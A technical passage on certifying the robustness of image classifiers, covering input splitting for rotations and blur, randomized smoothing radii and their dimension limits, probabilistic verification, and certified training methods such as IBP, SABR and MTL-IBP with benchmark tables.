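Any choice of lines produces a convex enclosure, which can make a proof impossible. The developers of Semantify-NN constructed a case in which the pixel-by-pixel average of two rotated copies of a handwritten 3 looks like an 8. Any convex enclosure that contains both 3s also contains their average, which a good classifier should classify as an 8, so the proof must fail even with a complete verifier for the network. Brightness and blur do not have this problem because their images lie on a straight segment, which is already convex.

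Input splitting fixes this. The verifier cuts the range of angles into pieces and runs a separate proof for each, so the two 3s no longer share an enclosure. With ten pieces per parameter, a rotation needs 10 proofs and a translation in two directions needs 100. An MNIST image whose 784 pixels vary independently would need 10⁷⁸⁴.

Semantify-NN also supports a kind of splitting that needs less computation, which fits separate bounds to parts of the range and combines them in a single run of the network verifier. On one digit classifier, using ten parts raised the average certified rotation from 0.5 to 2.0 degrees. Running the verifier separately for every half degree, and splitting each half degree into finer parts, raised it to 48.5 degrees. A grid search found the first harmful rotation at 49.8 degrees on average, only 1.3 degrees higher. The separate runs number at least 97 per image and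 grow in proportion to the range.

Splitting can achieve more than a better enclosure. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) tested rotations from −30 to 30 degrees on 100 MNIST images, 98 of which the network classified correctly. Their tool, Super-DeepG, uses linear enclosures.

| Enclosure | Width of each piece | Certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
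| Linear | 6° | 86% | 1.14 s |
| Piecewise linear | 6° | 91% | 28.3 s |
| Linear | 1° | 98% | 0.40 s |

With one-degree pieces, straight-line bounds certified every correctly classified image, so tighter bounds could not have certified any more. The last row also has the shortest runtime, because shorter pieces need fewer samples and a coarser grid. The piecewise linear results come from Batten and colleagues' own experiments, which ran on different hardware.

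The original DeepG also certifies 98% with one-degree pieces, but it took 211 seconds per image in the same tests. Cohen and colleagues noticed that the best lower line always touches at least one sample, since otherwise it could move up. Super-DeepG therefore uses a short formula to compute the best line through each sample and keeps the best one, instead of calling a linear programming solver for each pixel. It also replaces the step-by-step search for overshoots with a fixed grid. Super-DeepG can then process all pixels in parallel on a GPU, which DeepG cannot use, so part of the speed-up comes from the hardware.

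Splitting the transformation ranges into smaller pieces also reduces the advantage of piecewise linear bounds over linear ones. Batten and colleagues combined small rotations and shearings on CIFAR-10 and split the ranges into four cases. Piecewise linear bounds certified 66% of the images and linear bounds 65%. DeepG had certified 54.2%, but most of the difference is due to its weaker network verifier.

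Fast interval methods rely even more heavily on splitting. For rotations of up to 10 degrees either way on a CIFAR-10 network, FGV, one such tool, certified 23% of images using ten million pieces and 443 seconds per image. Super-DeepG certified 65% with 20 pieces in about two seconds. FGV did no better with ten million pieces than with one million. Finer pieces should in principle keep tightening the bounds, so the plateau may come from limited numerical precision.

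The ranking changes on networks trained for FGV. On digits, FGV certified 94.2% in two milliseconds per image, while Super-DeepG certified 94.3% in 0.17 seconds. Once training has made the intervals tight, a crude enclosure with many pieces can certify almost as many images in much less time. These deterministic methods have made less progress on large photographs. Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) reported a certified accuracy of 30.4% for rotations of up to 30 degrees on ImageNet, but their method is based on random noise.

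### Are fewer parameters enough?

A small number of parameters does not by itself make a bound tight. Take a network with one parameter t in [−1, 1] and two neurons that both compute ReLU(t). One raises the margin and the other lowers it:

m = 0.4 + ReLU(t) − ReLU(t).

The true margin is always 0.4. Linear bounds use a lower line αt for the first neuron and the upper line (t + 1)/2 for the second. The best slope, α = ½, gives a lower bound of −0.1 on the margin, so certification fails. If the verifier splits the range at t = 0, both neurons are stable in each half and the bound is exactly 0.4. Linear bounds can therefore be loose even with a single parameter, but removing the looseness here takes little computation because there is only one range to split.

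How much compute splitting takes also depends on how the parameter changes the input. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* covers perturbations of images, speech and health data, each controlled by a single parameter. Some are filters, which act linearly. Others warp time, taking each value in a recording from a slightly earlier or later moment, and this requires interpolation, as rotating an image does. The paper's tool expresses the interpolation with ReLUs. Even with only one parameter per problem, existing verifiers settled 4,289 of 5,508 problems (78%) within 60 seconds and left the other 22% open.

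The claim that fewer parameters mean tighter bounds holds best when the parameters act linearly or their ranges are short enough to split. It also requires the verifier to keep the parameters in its calculation.

### Giving the pixels some freedom back

Real cameras blur an image and add noise at the same time. In *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026), Duong, Nguyen and colleagues studied the effect of making a blur less rigid. They first gave each kernel weight its own variable, then also let each pixel vary independently by up to 0.04. The table shows the results for α,β-CROWN on 300 problems based on horizontal motion blur, with a limit of 30 seconds each.

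| Perturbation set | Proved | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed blur pattern, variable strength | 169 | 73 | 58 |
| Kernel weights vary separately | 135 | 120 | 45 |
| The same, with noise on half the pixels | 75 | 163 | 62 |
| The same, with noise on every pixel | 50 | 206 | 44 |

The number of proofs fell by more than two thirds, mainly because the networks are less robust to the larger sets rather than because the bounds were looser. The number of counterexamples nearly tripled, and the verifier left fewer problems undecided at the end than at the start.

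Another experiment does show verification getting harder. When the share of free weights in randomly chosen kernels rose from 20% to 100%, proofs fell from 132 to 74, counterexamples fell from 81 to 58, and undecided cases rose from 87 to 168. If the larger sets contain the smaller ones, at least 81 problems must still have had counterexamples, so the verifier missed some it had found before. A 5 × 5 kernel has up to 25 free weights, and splitting each weight's range into ten pieces would give 10²⁵ cases.

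Free weights can also produce changes outside the intended family. The weights of a blur normally add up to 1, which preserves the image's brightness. To cover motion blur at every angle from 0 to 45 degrees, Duong and colleagues let eleven weights vary separately between 0 and 0.2, so their total can exceed 2. Some counterexamples may therefore result more from brightening than from blur. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* gives this risk of spurious solutions as a reason to keep a single variable, although that misses patterns in which the weights change in other proportions.

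### When a network generates the changes

Some changes have no formula that a verifier can handle. *veriFIRE* (2026) concerns a wildfire detector whose sensor blurs its target. The manufacturer's blur model depends on the target's intensity, the spread of the blur and two position offsets, but it uses operations that verification tools do not support. The project trained a second network to imitate the blur model and placed it before the detector. The verifier then works with these four inputs instead of every pixel in a patch.

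The proof covers the patches that the generator produces, which may differ slightly from those of the manufacturer's model. *veriFIRE* describes the difference as negligible compared with the sensor's own noise. That is a reasonable engineering argument, but a small error on sampled patches does not rule out a larger one between the samples. Closing the gap formally would require a proven limit e on the error of each pixel, perhaps from a search like DeepG's. Adding independent noise of up to e to each pixel of the generator's output would then cover the manufacturer's model too. If e is small, this added noise should loosen the bound very little.

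A generator trained on photographs can't be checked against a reference formula. In *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024) warn that such a generator can bias the verification result and gives users little control over the changes it makes. For the task of locating parked aircraft in overhead images, they instead let the user supply a set of altered images. The perturbation set is the convex hull of these images and the original, so its parameters are the proportions in which the images are mixed.

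The convex hull of an image and its transformed copies describes brightness and contrast changes exactly, but it fits other changes less well. For example, the hull of an image and a copy rotated by 10 degrees consists of weighted averages of the two, which generally don't include the copy rotated by 5 degrees. The set therefore contains images that no rotation produces and omits some that rotation does produce, so a tight bound over it gives little information about robustness to rotation.

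The natural way to check a learned generator is to measure how closely it can reproduce held-out real examples of the change. Large errors would show that the certificate misses some changes, while support for the perturbation set from small errors would extend only to conditions similar to those examples.

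## What changes when the certificate rests on random noise?

Randomness enters certificates in two ways. Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from a network's predictions on noisy copies of the input, and the certificate for that classifier still covers an adversary who picks the worst change in a set. Probabilistic verification keeps the original classifier and assumes that the change to the input is random, so it proves only that a harmful change is unlikely.

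### The radius that Gaussian noise guarantees

Smoothing starts from a base classifier f, which can be any program that labels inputs. The smoothed classifier g adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and returns the class that f is most likely to choose. Under this noise, f chooses the top class, A, with probability p. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how far an adversary must move the input before g can return a different class.

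A change δ of Euclidean length r moves the whole cloud of noisy inputs by δ. The proof uses only the fact that f returns A on a share p of the original cloud, so it must allow for the f that returns A least often on the moved cloud. This worst f returns other classes on the remaining share, 1 − p, choosing the points where the moved cloud is densest relative to the original. That ratio of densities depends only on a point's position along δ and rises steadily in that direction. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and returns A only on the side that δ points away from.

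This boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the input, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. After the move, A has the probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which is above one half as long as

r < σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified ℓ2 radius is 1.16. The argument does not depend on the network's layers or neurons, so it works for networks far too large for bound propagation.

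Brau and colleagues connect this result to Lipschitz bounds. For any f, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so it cannot fall to zero, where p is one half, within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p).

### In what sense the radius is tight

Cohen and colleagues (2019) also prove that for any perturbation longer than the certified radius, there is a base classifier with the same p whose smoothed version changes its answer, so p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. But the actual f may be far from this worst case, and the certified radius can still be well below the true radius for a particular smoothed classifier.

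Without smoothing, the nearest point where the two-pixel network's answer changes is (1.25, 0). The boundary is flat near that point but bends further along.

| Noise level σ | p | Certified radius | True radius of the smoothed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.994 | 1.245 | 1.248 |
| 1 | 0.867 | 1.11 | 1.16 |

Weak noise rarely reaches the bends in the decision boundary, so the boundary is almost flat, as in the proof, and the certificate is almost exact. Stronger noise reaches the bends more often, which makes the smoothed classifier less robust and loosens its certificate.

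### Estimating p from samples

For a neural network, p has no usable formula, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They run f on 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the top class, then on 100,000 more to find a lower limit on p with 99.9% confidence. The chance of a false certificate for an image is therefore at most 0.1%. In 2019, the procedure took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for one from ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

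The certified radius grows slowly with the number of samples. Even if all samples get the same prediction, 10,000 samples certify a radius of at most 3.2σ and 100,000 at most 3.8σ. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes smoothing as unsuitable for security-critical uses because some certificates may be false and reducing that risk takes many more samples. But when all samples get the same prediction, cutting the risk from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same radius only requires doubling their number.

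The certificate applies to the ideal classifier g, but a deployed system has to estimate g's answer by sampling. With 100 samples per ImageNet image, the estimate took 0.15 seconds and the system abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 samples, it abstained on 1%. An adversary can move an image within its certified radius to a point where class A has barely more than half of the probability. The answer of g is the same there, but the system will often abstain.

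The basic method is still in use. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) certifies CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 samples. Other recent work tries to avoid the sampling:

- *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network around the input, which makes certification nearly ten times faster.
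- *RRISE* (2026) trains a second model to predict the result of the sampling, so that one run replaces thousands. It then uses conformal calibration, a statistical correction based on held-out examples, to lower the prediction to a cautious limit on p.

Conformal calibration normally controls the error rate averaged over inputs like the held-out ones. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) offers less compute-intensive substitutes for certificates, with guarantees that are likewise "marginal", meaning they hold on average. Such guarantees give little assurance about a particular image, especially if an attacker chose it.

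Increasing the noise level σ allows larger radii but hides details that f needs. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets σ differ between inputs. An adversary could then change σ by changing the image, so the certificate requires σ to be constant in a region around the input.

### Choosing noise for other perturbation sets

Gaussian noise suits the ℓ2 ball because it is equally strong in every direction. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, looked for the best noise for other norms. For an ℓ1 budget, the best shape is a cube, with each pixel's noise drawn uniformly between −λ and λ.

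The proof for the cube is short. A change δ moves the cube, and the part that leaves its old position is at most a share ‖δ‖₁/(2λ) of its volume. Where the old and new cubes overlap, the answers of f count the same before and after. The probability of A therefore falls by at most that share, and the certified ℓ1 radius is

2λ(p − ½).

Uniform noise does not always give the larger radius. If both kinds of noise have a standard deviation of 0.5, an image with p = 0.99 gets an ℓ1 radius of 0.85 from uniform noise and 1.16 from Gaussian noise. At p = 0.7, uniform noise gives the larger radius, 0.35 against 0.26. Yang and colleagues proved that the cube has the advantage for images that the smoothed classifier only just gets right. These images matter for large radii because the strong noise needed to certify them lowers p.

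The table compares cube-shaped noise with Laplace noise, the previous best choice for ℓ1. Each entry is the highest certified accuracy across noise levels.

| ℓ1 radius | CIFAR-10, Laplace | CIFAR-10, uniform | ImageNet, Laplace | ImageNet, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 70% | 48% | 55% |
| 1 | 39% | 59% | 40% | 49% |
| 2 | 16% | 43% | 26% | 42% |
| 4 | 3% | 18% | 14% | 25% |

For changes to a few pixels, the noise can be discrete. Suppose it replaces each pixel with a random value 90% of the time and leaves it alone otherwise. If an adversary changes five pixels, the noise overwrites all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, which removes the adversary's changes. The probability of A can therefore fall by at most 41 percentage points, so any image with p above 0.91 is safe from five-pixel changes.

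To certify against a transformation, one can add noise to its parameter instead of to the pixels. If the noise is a random brightness shift with standard deviation 0.1, an adversary's shift moves the centre of a one-dimensional normal distribution, so the Gaussian formula still applies. At p = 0.99, the certificate covers brightness shifts of up to 0.23, or 59/255, regardless of the number of pixels. This requires two successive shifts to have the same effect as a single shift by their sum, which fails if the program clips pixel values in between. Rotations also fail this requirement because interpolating twice gives a different result from interpolating once, so a rotation certificate has to allow for that error.

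### Why independent pixel changes defeat smoothing

A certificate for an ℓ2 ball of radius R also covers the largest box inside it. For an image with d values, that box extends R/√d from the centre in each dimension. The radius of 1.16 therefore covers independent changes to each value of up to about 5.35/255 on CIFAR-10, but only 0.76/255 on a 224 × 224 colour image.

The ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues look quite different after this conversion.

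| ℓ2 radius | σ | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Change allowed in every value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0.33/255 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% | 0.66/255 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% | 1.3/255 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% | 2.0/255 |

Using a different noise distribution cannot help much. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers a base classifier that adds up all d pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. If an adversary raises every value by ε, the total rises by dε. Independent noise with standard deviation σ on each pixel gives the total a standard deviation of only σ√d, because positive and negative noise mostly cancel. An ε of a few times σ/√d is therefore enough to change the prediction.

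They use this to derive a limit for all independent, symmetric noise with a continuous distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the class probabilities alone cannot certify more than 16.3/255 on CIFAR-10 or 2.3/255 on a 224 × 224 image under any such noise. The cube that works well for ℓ1 has a far lower limit here, 0.14/255 on CIFAR-10.

Making the noise in different pixels depend on each other does not avoid the problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) prove in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that any noise that certifies a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every base classifier must have variance that grows in proportion to d in at least 99% of the pixels. They conclude that dividing the Gaussian radius by √d is almost the best smoothing can do. With Gaussian noise and p = 0.99, certifying 8/255 on a 224 × 224 colour image would require σ = 5.2,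 although pixel values range only from 0 to 1.

It is less clear whether so much noise makes classification impossible. Yang and colleagues prove a similar limit for smoothing that stays useful, but their definition of useful is demanding in the ℓ∞ case. The noise must leave any two images distinguishable if they differ by 1 in some pixel, even if they agree in all others. Image classifiers rarely need to make such fine distinctions. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise. If a 56 × 56 image is enlarged to 224 × 224 with the same content, averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels reduces the noise by a factor of four. This allows four times as much noise, which cancels the fourfold increase in √d. The ℓ∞ radius shrinks with resolution only if the extra pixels carry detail that the classifier needs.

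### Using more information than one probability

These limits apply to certificates that use only the class probabilities, so more information about f can give a larger radius. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) also uses the gradient of the smoothed score. In the two-pixel network with σ = 1, the flat boundary assumed in the proof would make p fall by 0.215 per unit of distance at the nominal input. The true rate is 0.203, which rules out that flat boundary, so the certified radius could exceed 1.11.

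The gradient must also be estimated from samples. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains that the estimates of p and the gradient must share the permitted risk of error, so the bound on p becomes more conservative. With few samples or many pixels, this can weaken the certificate more than the gradient information strengthens it.

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) instead measures how f behaves under a second noise distribution. A worst-case classifier then has to match both measurements, which excludes some of the most harmful classifiers. The survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) lists this as a possible answer to the dimension problem, but one that adds computing time.

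### When the change itself is random

An adversary can make pixel changes add up, but independent random changes largely cancel. Suppose a margin depends on 784 pixels, each with a weight of 1, and each pixel has independent uniform noise between −ε and ε. The worst case lowers the margin by 784ε. The standard deviation of the total noise is √784 × ε/√3, or about 16ε, which is about 48 times smaller than the worst case.

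Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, build this cancellation into linear bound propagation. The verifier computes a linear lower bound on the margin as usual, with pixel weights w and the value μ at the nominal input. Instead of minimising the bound over the box, it limits the probability that random noise makes the bound negative. If the noise in each pixel is independent, symmetric and at most ε, Hoeffding's inequality gives

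probability of failure ≤ exp(−μ²/(2ε²‖w‖₂²)).

μ must be at least 4.3ε‖w‖₂ for a failure rate of at most one in 10,000, and more than ε‖w‖₁ for a worst-case certificate. With 784 equal weights, the first condition allows 6.5 times as much noise as the second.

The gains on real networks were much smaller. The table gives the average radius over ten images for networks with ReLUs.

| Network | Worst case (CROWN) | Random noise, 99.99% | Random noise, 50% | Gain at 99.99% |
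|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 0.0578 | 76% |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.0240 | 0.0352 | 0.0359 | 47% |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 0.0129 | 34% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0023 | 0.0026 | 0.0027 | 16% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0019 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 | 11% |

Lowering the required probability from 99.99% to 50% barely increases the radius, so the last step no longer limits it. PROVEN still bounds each ReLU with lines that must hold over the whole box, and these lines loosen quickly as the box grows. The two-pixel network shows the same loss. Its answer never changes over the box [−1, 1]², but the linear bound 0.5 − x₁ is positive for only 75% of uniform noise, and Hoeffding's inequality, which is weak for so few pixels, guarantees just 12%.

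A guarantee that holds with high probability under random noise gives little protection against an adversary. In the example with 784 equal weights, a margin of 120ε is enough for the 99.99% guarantee, but an adversary can remove that margin by changing every pixel by about 0.15ε.

The guarantee also depends on the assumed noise. If all 784 pixels share the same random brightness shift, their changes don't cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is 28 times what it would be if the pixels varied independently. Weng and colleagues can handle correlated noise if it is Gaussian, but Gaussian noise sometimes falls outside the box, where the linear bound need not hold. They limit the noise so that 99.7% of it stays inside, following the usual three-standard-deviation rule. If this rule holds only for each pixel separately, all 784 independent pixels stay inside 12% of the time, and a valid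 guarantee would need weaker noise.

### Estimating neuron ranges by sampling

PT-LiRPA, the method in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025), runs random inputs from the box through the network and records the lowest and highest values that reach each hidden neuron. These ranges replace the usual intermediate bounds, and the rest of the linear calculation stays the same.

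The sampled ranges can be too narrow, so the result is no longer a proof for every input. The weaker of the method's two guarantees covers only a chosen fraction of the box. With 350,000 samples, one can be 99% confident that at most about 13 in a million inputs go beyond one end of a neuron's range. But those inputs may be the ones an adversary looks for. If a neuron adds up 784 pixels, the largest total in 350,000 random samples is typically about 75ε, less than a tenth of the true maximum of 784ε.

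To cover the whole box, Marzari and colleagues widen each range by an amount estimated from the spacing of the most extreme samples. The estimate relies on extreme value theory and assumes that values near the true limit follow a particular kind of distribution. Samples as far from the limit as those in this example provide little evidence for that assumption. In one check on a digit network, the final bounds contained the exact ranges of all ten outputs, but the check covered only one image.

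The next table gives the reported average certified radii for two networks. The methods give different guarantees, so a larger radius is not always a better certificate.

| Method | MNIST, 3 layers | CIFAR-10, 7 layers | What the radius covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 0.0311 | 0.0020 | Every change in the box |
| PROVEN | 0.0352 | 0.0021 | Random noise in the box, with a stated probability |
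| Randomized smoothing | 0.0345 | 0.0063 | Every change, but for the smoothed classifier |
| CROWN with PT-LiRPA | 0.0665 | 0.0047 | Every change in the box, if the estimated ranges hold |

The figures for PROVEN come from its own paper and probably concern different images. On 24 TinyImageNet problems from the 2022 verification competition, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 15, found counterexamples for 3 and left 6 undecided. With PT-LiRPA, it reported all six as robust, with a stated confidence of at least 99%. Those six reports can't be checked within the experiment because it doesn't include exact answers for them.

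## What does it cost to train a network whose bounds are tight?

Certified training includes a certified bound in the training objective to produce a network that a verifier can bound tightly. Such a network is usually less accurate on unaltered images, and it can also be less robust than one whose bounds are loose.

### Training on the bound

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how bad its answers are. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which depends only on the margins:

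loss = log(1 + the sum of e^(−m_j) over all rivals j).

Robust training would ideally replace each margin with its smallest value over the perturbation set, but that value is too slow to compute. Adversarial training instead uses the margins at an input found by PGD, so it may underestimate the worst loss. Certified training uses certified bounds on the margins, so it may overestimate that loss.

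For the two-pixel network over the box, the loss is 0.08 at the nominal input and 0.47 at the worst input. IBP's bound of −1.5 gives a loss of 1.70, so training on this bound penalises the network far more than its true worst-case loss warrants.

Suppose training can change how strongly the two neurons respond to the second pixel, so that they compute ReLU(x₁ + ax₂) and ReLU(x₁ − ax₂) with a between 0 and 1. The true smallest margin is 0.5 for every such a, because the effects of x₂ cancel at the worst inputs. Adversarial training at the worst input (1, 0) therefore does not push a in either direction. The IBP bound, however, is 0.5 − 2a, so IBP training pushes a to zero, where the bound is exact but the network ignores the second pixel. If that pixel helped to tell the classes apart, tightening the bound this way reduces accuracy.

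### What happens to the weights and neurons

The same pressure acts on every layer, since IBP's intervals widen with the absolute size of the weights. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, measured the effects by training a seven-layer convolutional network with each of the main methods. They ran 50 noisy copies of each image through each network and counted neurons that changed state as unstable. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, IBP training left about a third as many unstable neurons as EDAC, a strong form of adversarial training, which gives branch and bound fewer neurons to split.

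A network can also make a neuron stable by keeping it switched off. With ordinary training, about 43% of the neurons are active on an unaltered digit, and IBP training is known to deactivate neurons. The evidence is mixed on whether this wastes capacity. At a radius of 0.1, the newer methods TAPS and MTL-IBP switched off more neurons than IBP but classified and certified more digits. At 0.3 they kept more neurons active, while on CIFAR-10 no certified method did so at the larger radius.

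IBP training lowers accuracy much more than adversarial training does. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 91.27% of images correctly after ordinary training, 88.67% after adversarial training for a radius of 2/255, and 67.49% after IBP training. Adversarial training, which makes the network harder to attack, lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and IBP training, which makes its robustness provable, lowered it by another 21. At 8/255, the corresponding drops were about 13 and 30 points.

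Almost no robustness can be proved for networks trained only adversarially. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) ran branch and bound on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks for up to 600 seconds per image. Branch and bound certified 1.2% of the first 500 images at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and none at 8/255.

On easier tasks, the loss of ordinary accuracy can be very small. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, TAPS reached an ordinary accuracy of 99.16% and a verified accuracy of 98.52%, while standard training reached an ordinary accuracy of 99.50%.

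### Why looser bounds train better

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, found that tighter relaxations were worse for training, even though they penalise a network for fewer weaknesses it doesn't have. They trained a convolutional digit classifier with each of five relaxations and certified each resulting network with the relaxation used to train it. The tightness score in the table summarises how many images each relaxation certifies across a range of radii on an ordinarily trained network, and higher means tighter.

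| Relaxation | Tightness score | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity | Verified accuracy, radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% |

CROWN-IBP takes the hidden neurons' intervals from IBP and uses CROWN only for the final bound. hBox uses IBP's intervals for unstable neurons but keeps the exact linear relation for stable ones.

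The paradox must come from the search for good weights. hBox is always at least as tight as IBP, so it certifies every image that IBP certifies on the same network. If an optimiser could find the best possible weights for each relaxation, hBox would do at least as well as IBP. Jovanović and colleagues attribute hBox's failure to two properties of the loss that make gradient descent harder.

One problem is that the bound can jump when a weight changes slightly. Take a network that outputs 1 + ReLU(x + w), where x ranges over [−1, 1] and w is a weight. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1. When w is at most zero, CROWN uses 0 as the lower line for the ReLU, which gives the exact bound. When w is positive, CROWN uses the line x + w instead, so the bound drops from 1 to nearly 0 as w crosses zero. The gradient of the bound is zero just before the switch, so training can't use it to anticipate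 the drop.

hBox can even send the search the wrong way. For the output ReLU(x + w) − ReLU(x + w), which is always zero, its bound is −1 − w while the neurons are unstable. Gradient steps therefore lower w, although raising it to 1 would make the neurons stable and the bound exact.

The other property is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move along a straight line, the IBP bound changes piecewise linearly. Fast-Lin and CROWN use upper lines with slope u/(u − l), where both u and l depend on the weights. Each layer combines many such fractions, so the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, their degree can reach 60,000. Such a function can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

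The table fits this explanation, but it compares only five relaxations, which differ in several ways, so it is weak evidence about causes. A more direct test widened IBP's intervals before every ReLU. With a constant widening of 2 at each end, verified accuracy was 73.4%. When the widening instead jumped between 0 and 2 as the intervals moved, the bounds were tighter. Accuracy rose to 78.3% with few jumps but fell to 11.3% with a thousand times as many, about what a network achieves by always predicting the same digit. Discontinuities can therefore ruin training, but a few of them matter less than tightness does.

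The paradox that training with tighter bounds often gives lower certified accuracy also has exceptions. On one Fashion-MNIST network, certified accuracy was 41.1% with CROWN-IBP training and 40.4% with IBP, which uses looser bounds. In the later CTBENCH experiments on CIFAR-10, a version of CROWN-IBP gave certified accuracy about 1 point higher than IBP at a perturbation radius of 2/255, but nearly 3 points lower at 8/255.

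### Less tightness, better networks

Mao, Müller and colleagues call the ratio of the exact output radius to IBP's output radius "propagation tightness". In the two-pixel network with adjustable weight a, it is 1/(1 + a) where both neurons are active. It rises from 0.5 to 1 as training removes the second pixel's influence, so a high value can indicate that the network no longer uses part of its input.

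Mao and colleagues compared propagation tightness with verified accuracy across training methods. At the smaller radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, ranking the methods by tightness gave the exact reverse of ranking them by verified accuracy, and the networks with the highest verified accuracy had a tightness close to zero. At the larger radii, the pattern was less clear, and the networks trained for those radii had much tighter intervals.

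Low tightness is affordable because the final check no longer uses IBP alone. Branch and bound can remove some looseness after training, so the training only has to make the network easy enough for that stronger verifier. Several methods reduce the pressure from IBP accordingly:

- SABR runs PGD to find a harmful input, then applies IBP only to a small box around it. In the two-pixel network, a small box of radius 0.1 next to (1, 0) gives the bound 0.5 − 0.2a, so the bound depends on a only a tenth as strongly as before.
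- TAPS applies IBP to the first part of the network and PGD to the rest. IBP overestimates the worst loss and PGD underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box.
- MTL-IBP adds the two losses, with weight τ on the IBP loss and 1 − τ on the PGD loss.

The resulting loss may be lower than the true worst-case loss. Any certificate is still valid, because a sound verifier has to check the finished network.

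Two methods from 2026 train a student network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, replaces the PGD loss in MTL-IBP with one that trains the student to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. De Palma's CC-Dist instead matches the two networks' activations just before the last layer. AD-CERT puts a weight of 0.01 on the IBP loss at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, reducing this weight raised ordinary accuracy. It also raised verified accuracy up to a point, beyond which the network became very hard to certify.

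### Results on CIFAR-10

Melis and colleagues collected the following results. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on unaltered images.

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Verified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Verified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| TAPS or STAPS | 77.05% | 64.21% | 49.96% | 35.25% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
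| CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet (not a ReLU network) | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

At 2/255, the newer methods recover about half of the clean accuracy that IBP loses, and certify more images. At 8/255, clean accuracy has improved by a few points, but verified accuracy on ReLU networks has hardly changed.

Loose bounds explain little of the remaining gap. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, left 68.39% of images unbroken on the AD-CERT network at 2/255 and 36.69% at 8/255. The network's robustness is uncertain on at most 3.3% and 0.9% of images, respectively. The same attacks left 72.41% and 41.99% of images unbroken on the adversarially trained teachers. The teachers may well be more robust than their students, even though almost none of that robustness can be proved.

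A training step takes about twice as long with IBP as with ordinary training, and about ten times as long with MTL-IBP using eight attack steps. For AD-CERT at 2/255, training took about 7 hours and certification about three days on part of one A100 GPU.

### How much of the progress is real?

Each method in the table has settings that trade clean accuracy against verified accuracy, so one pair of numbers shows only one possible compromise. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should compare Pareto fronts, the sets of results for which neither accuracy can improve without lowering the other. They searched 300 settings per method and benchmark, and in most cases found better compromises than the published ones.

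This tuning greatly improved older methods. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy rose by nearly 6 points over the best earlier result. SABR and MTL-IBP still led at that radius, with SABR generally better on clean accuracy and MTL-IBP slightly better on verified accuracy. At 8/255, all four tested methods, including plain IBP, contributed to the combined front, which means that much of the apparent progress there came from comparisons with poorly tuned baselines.

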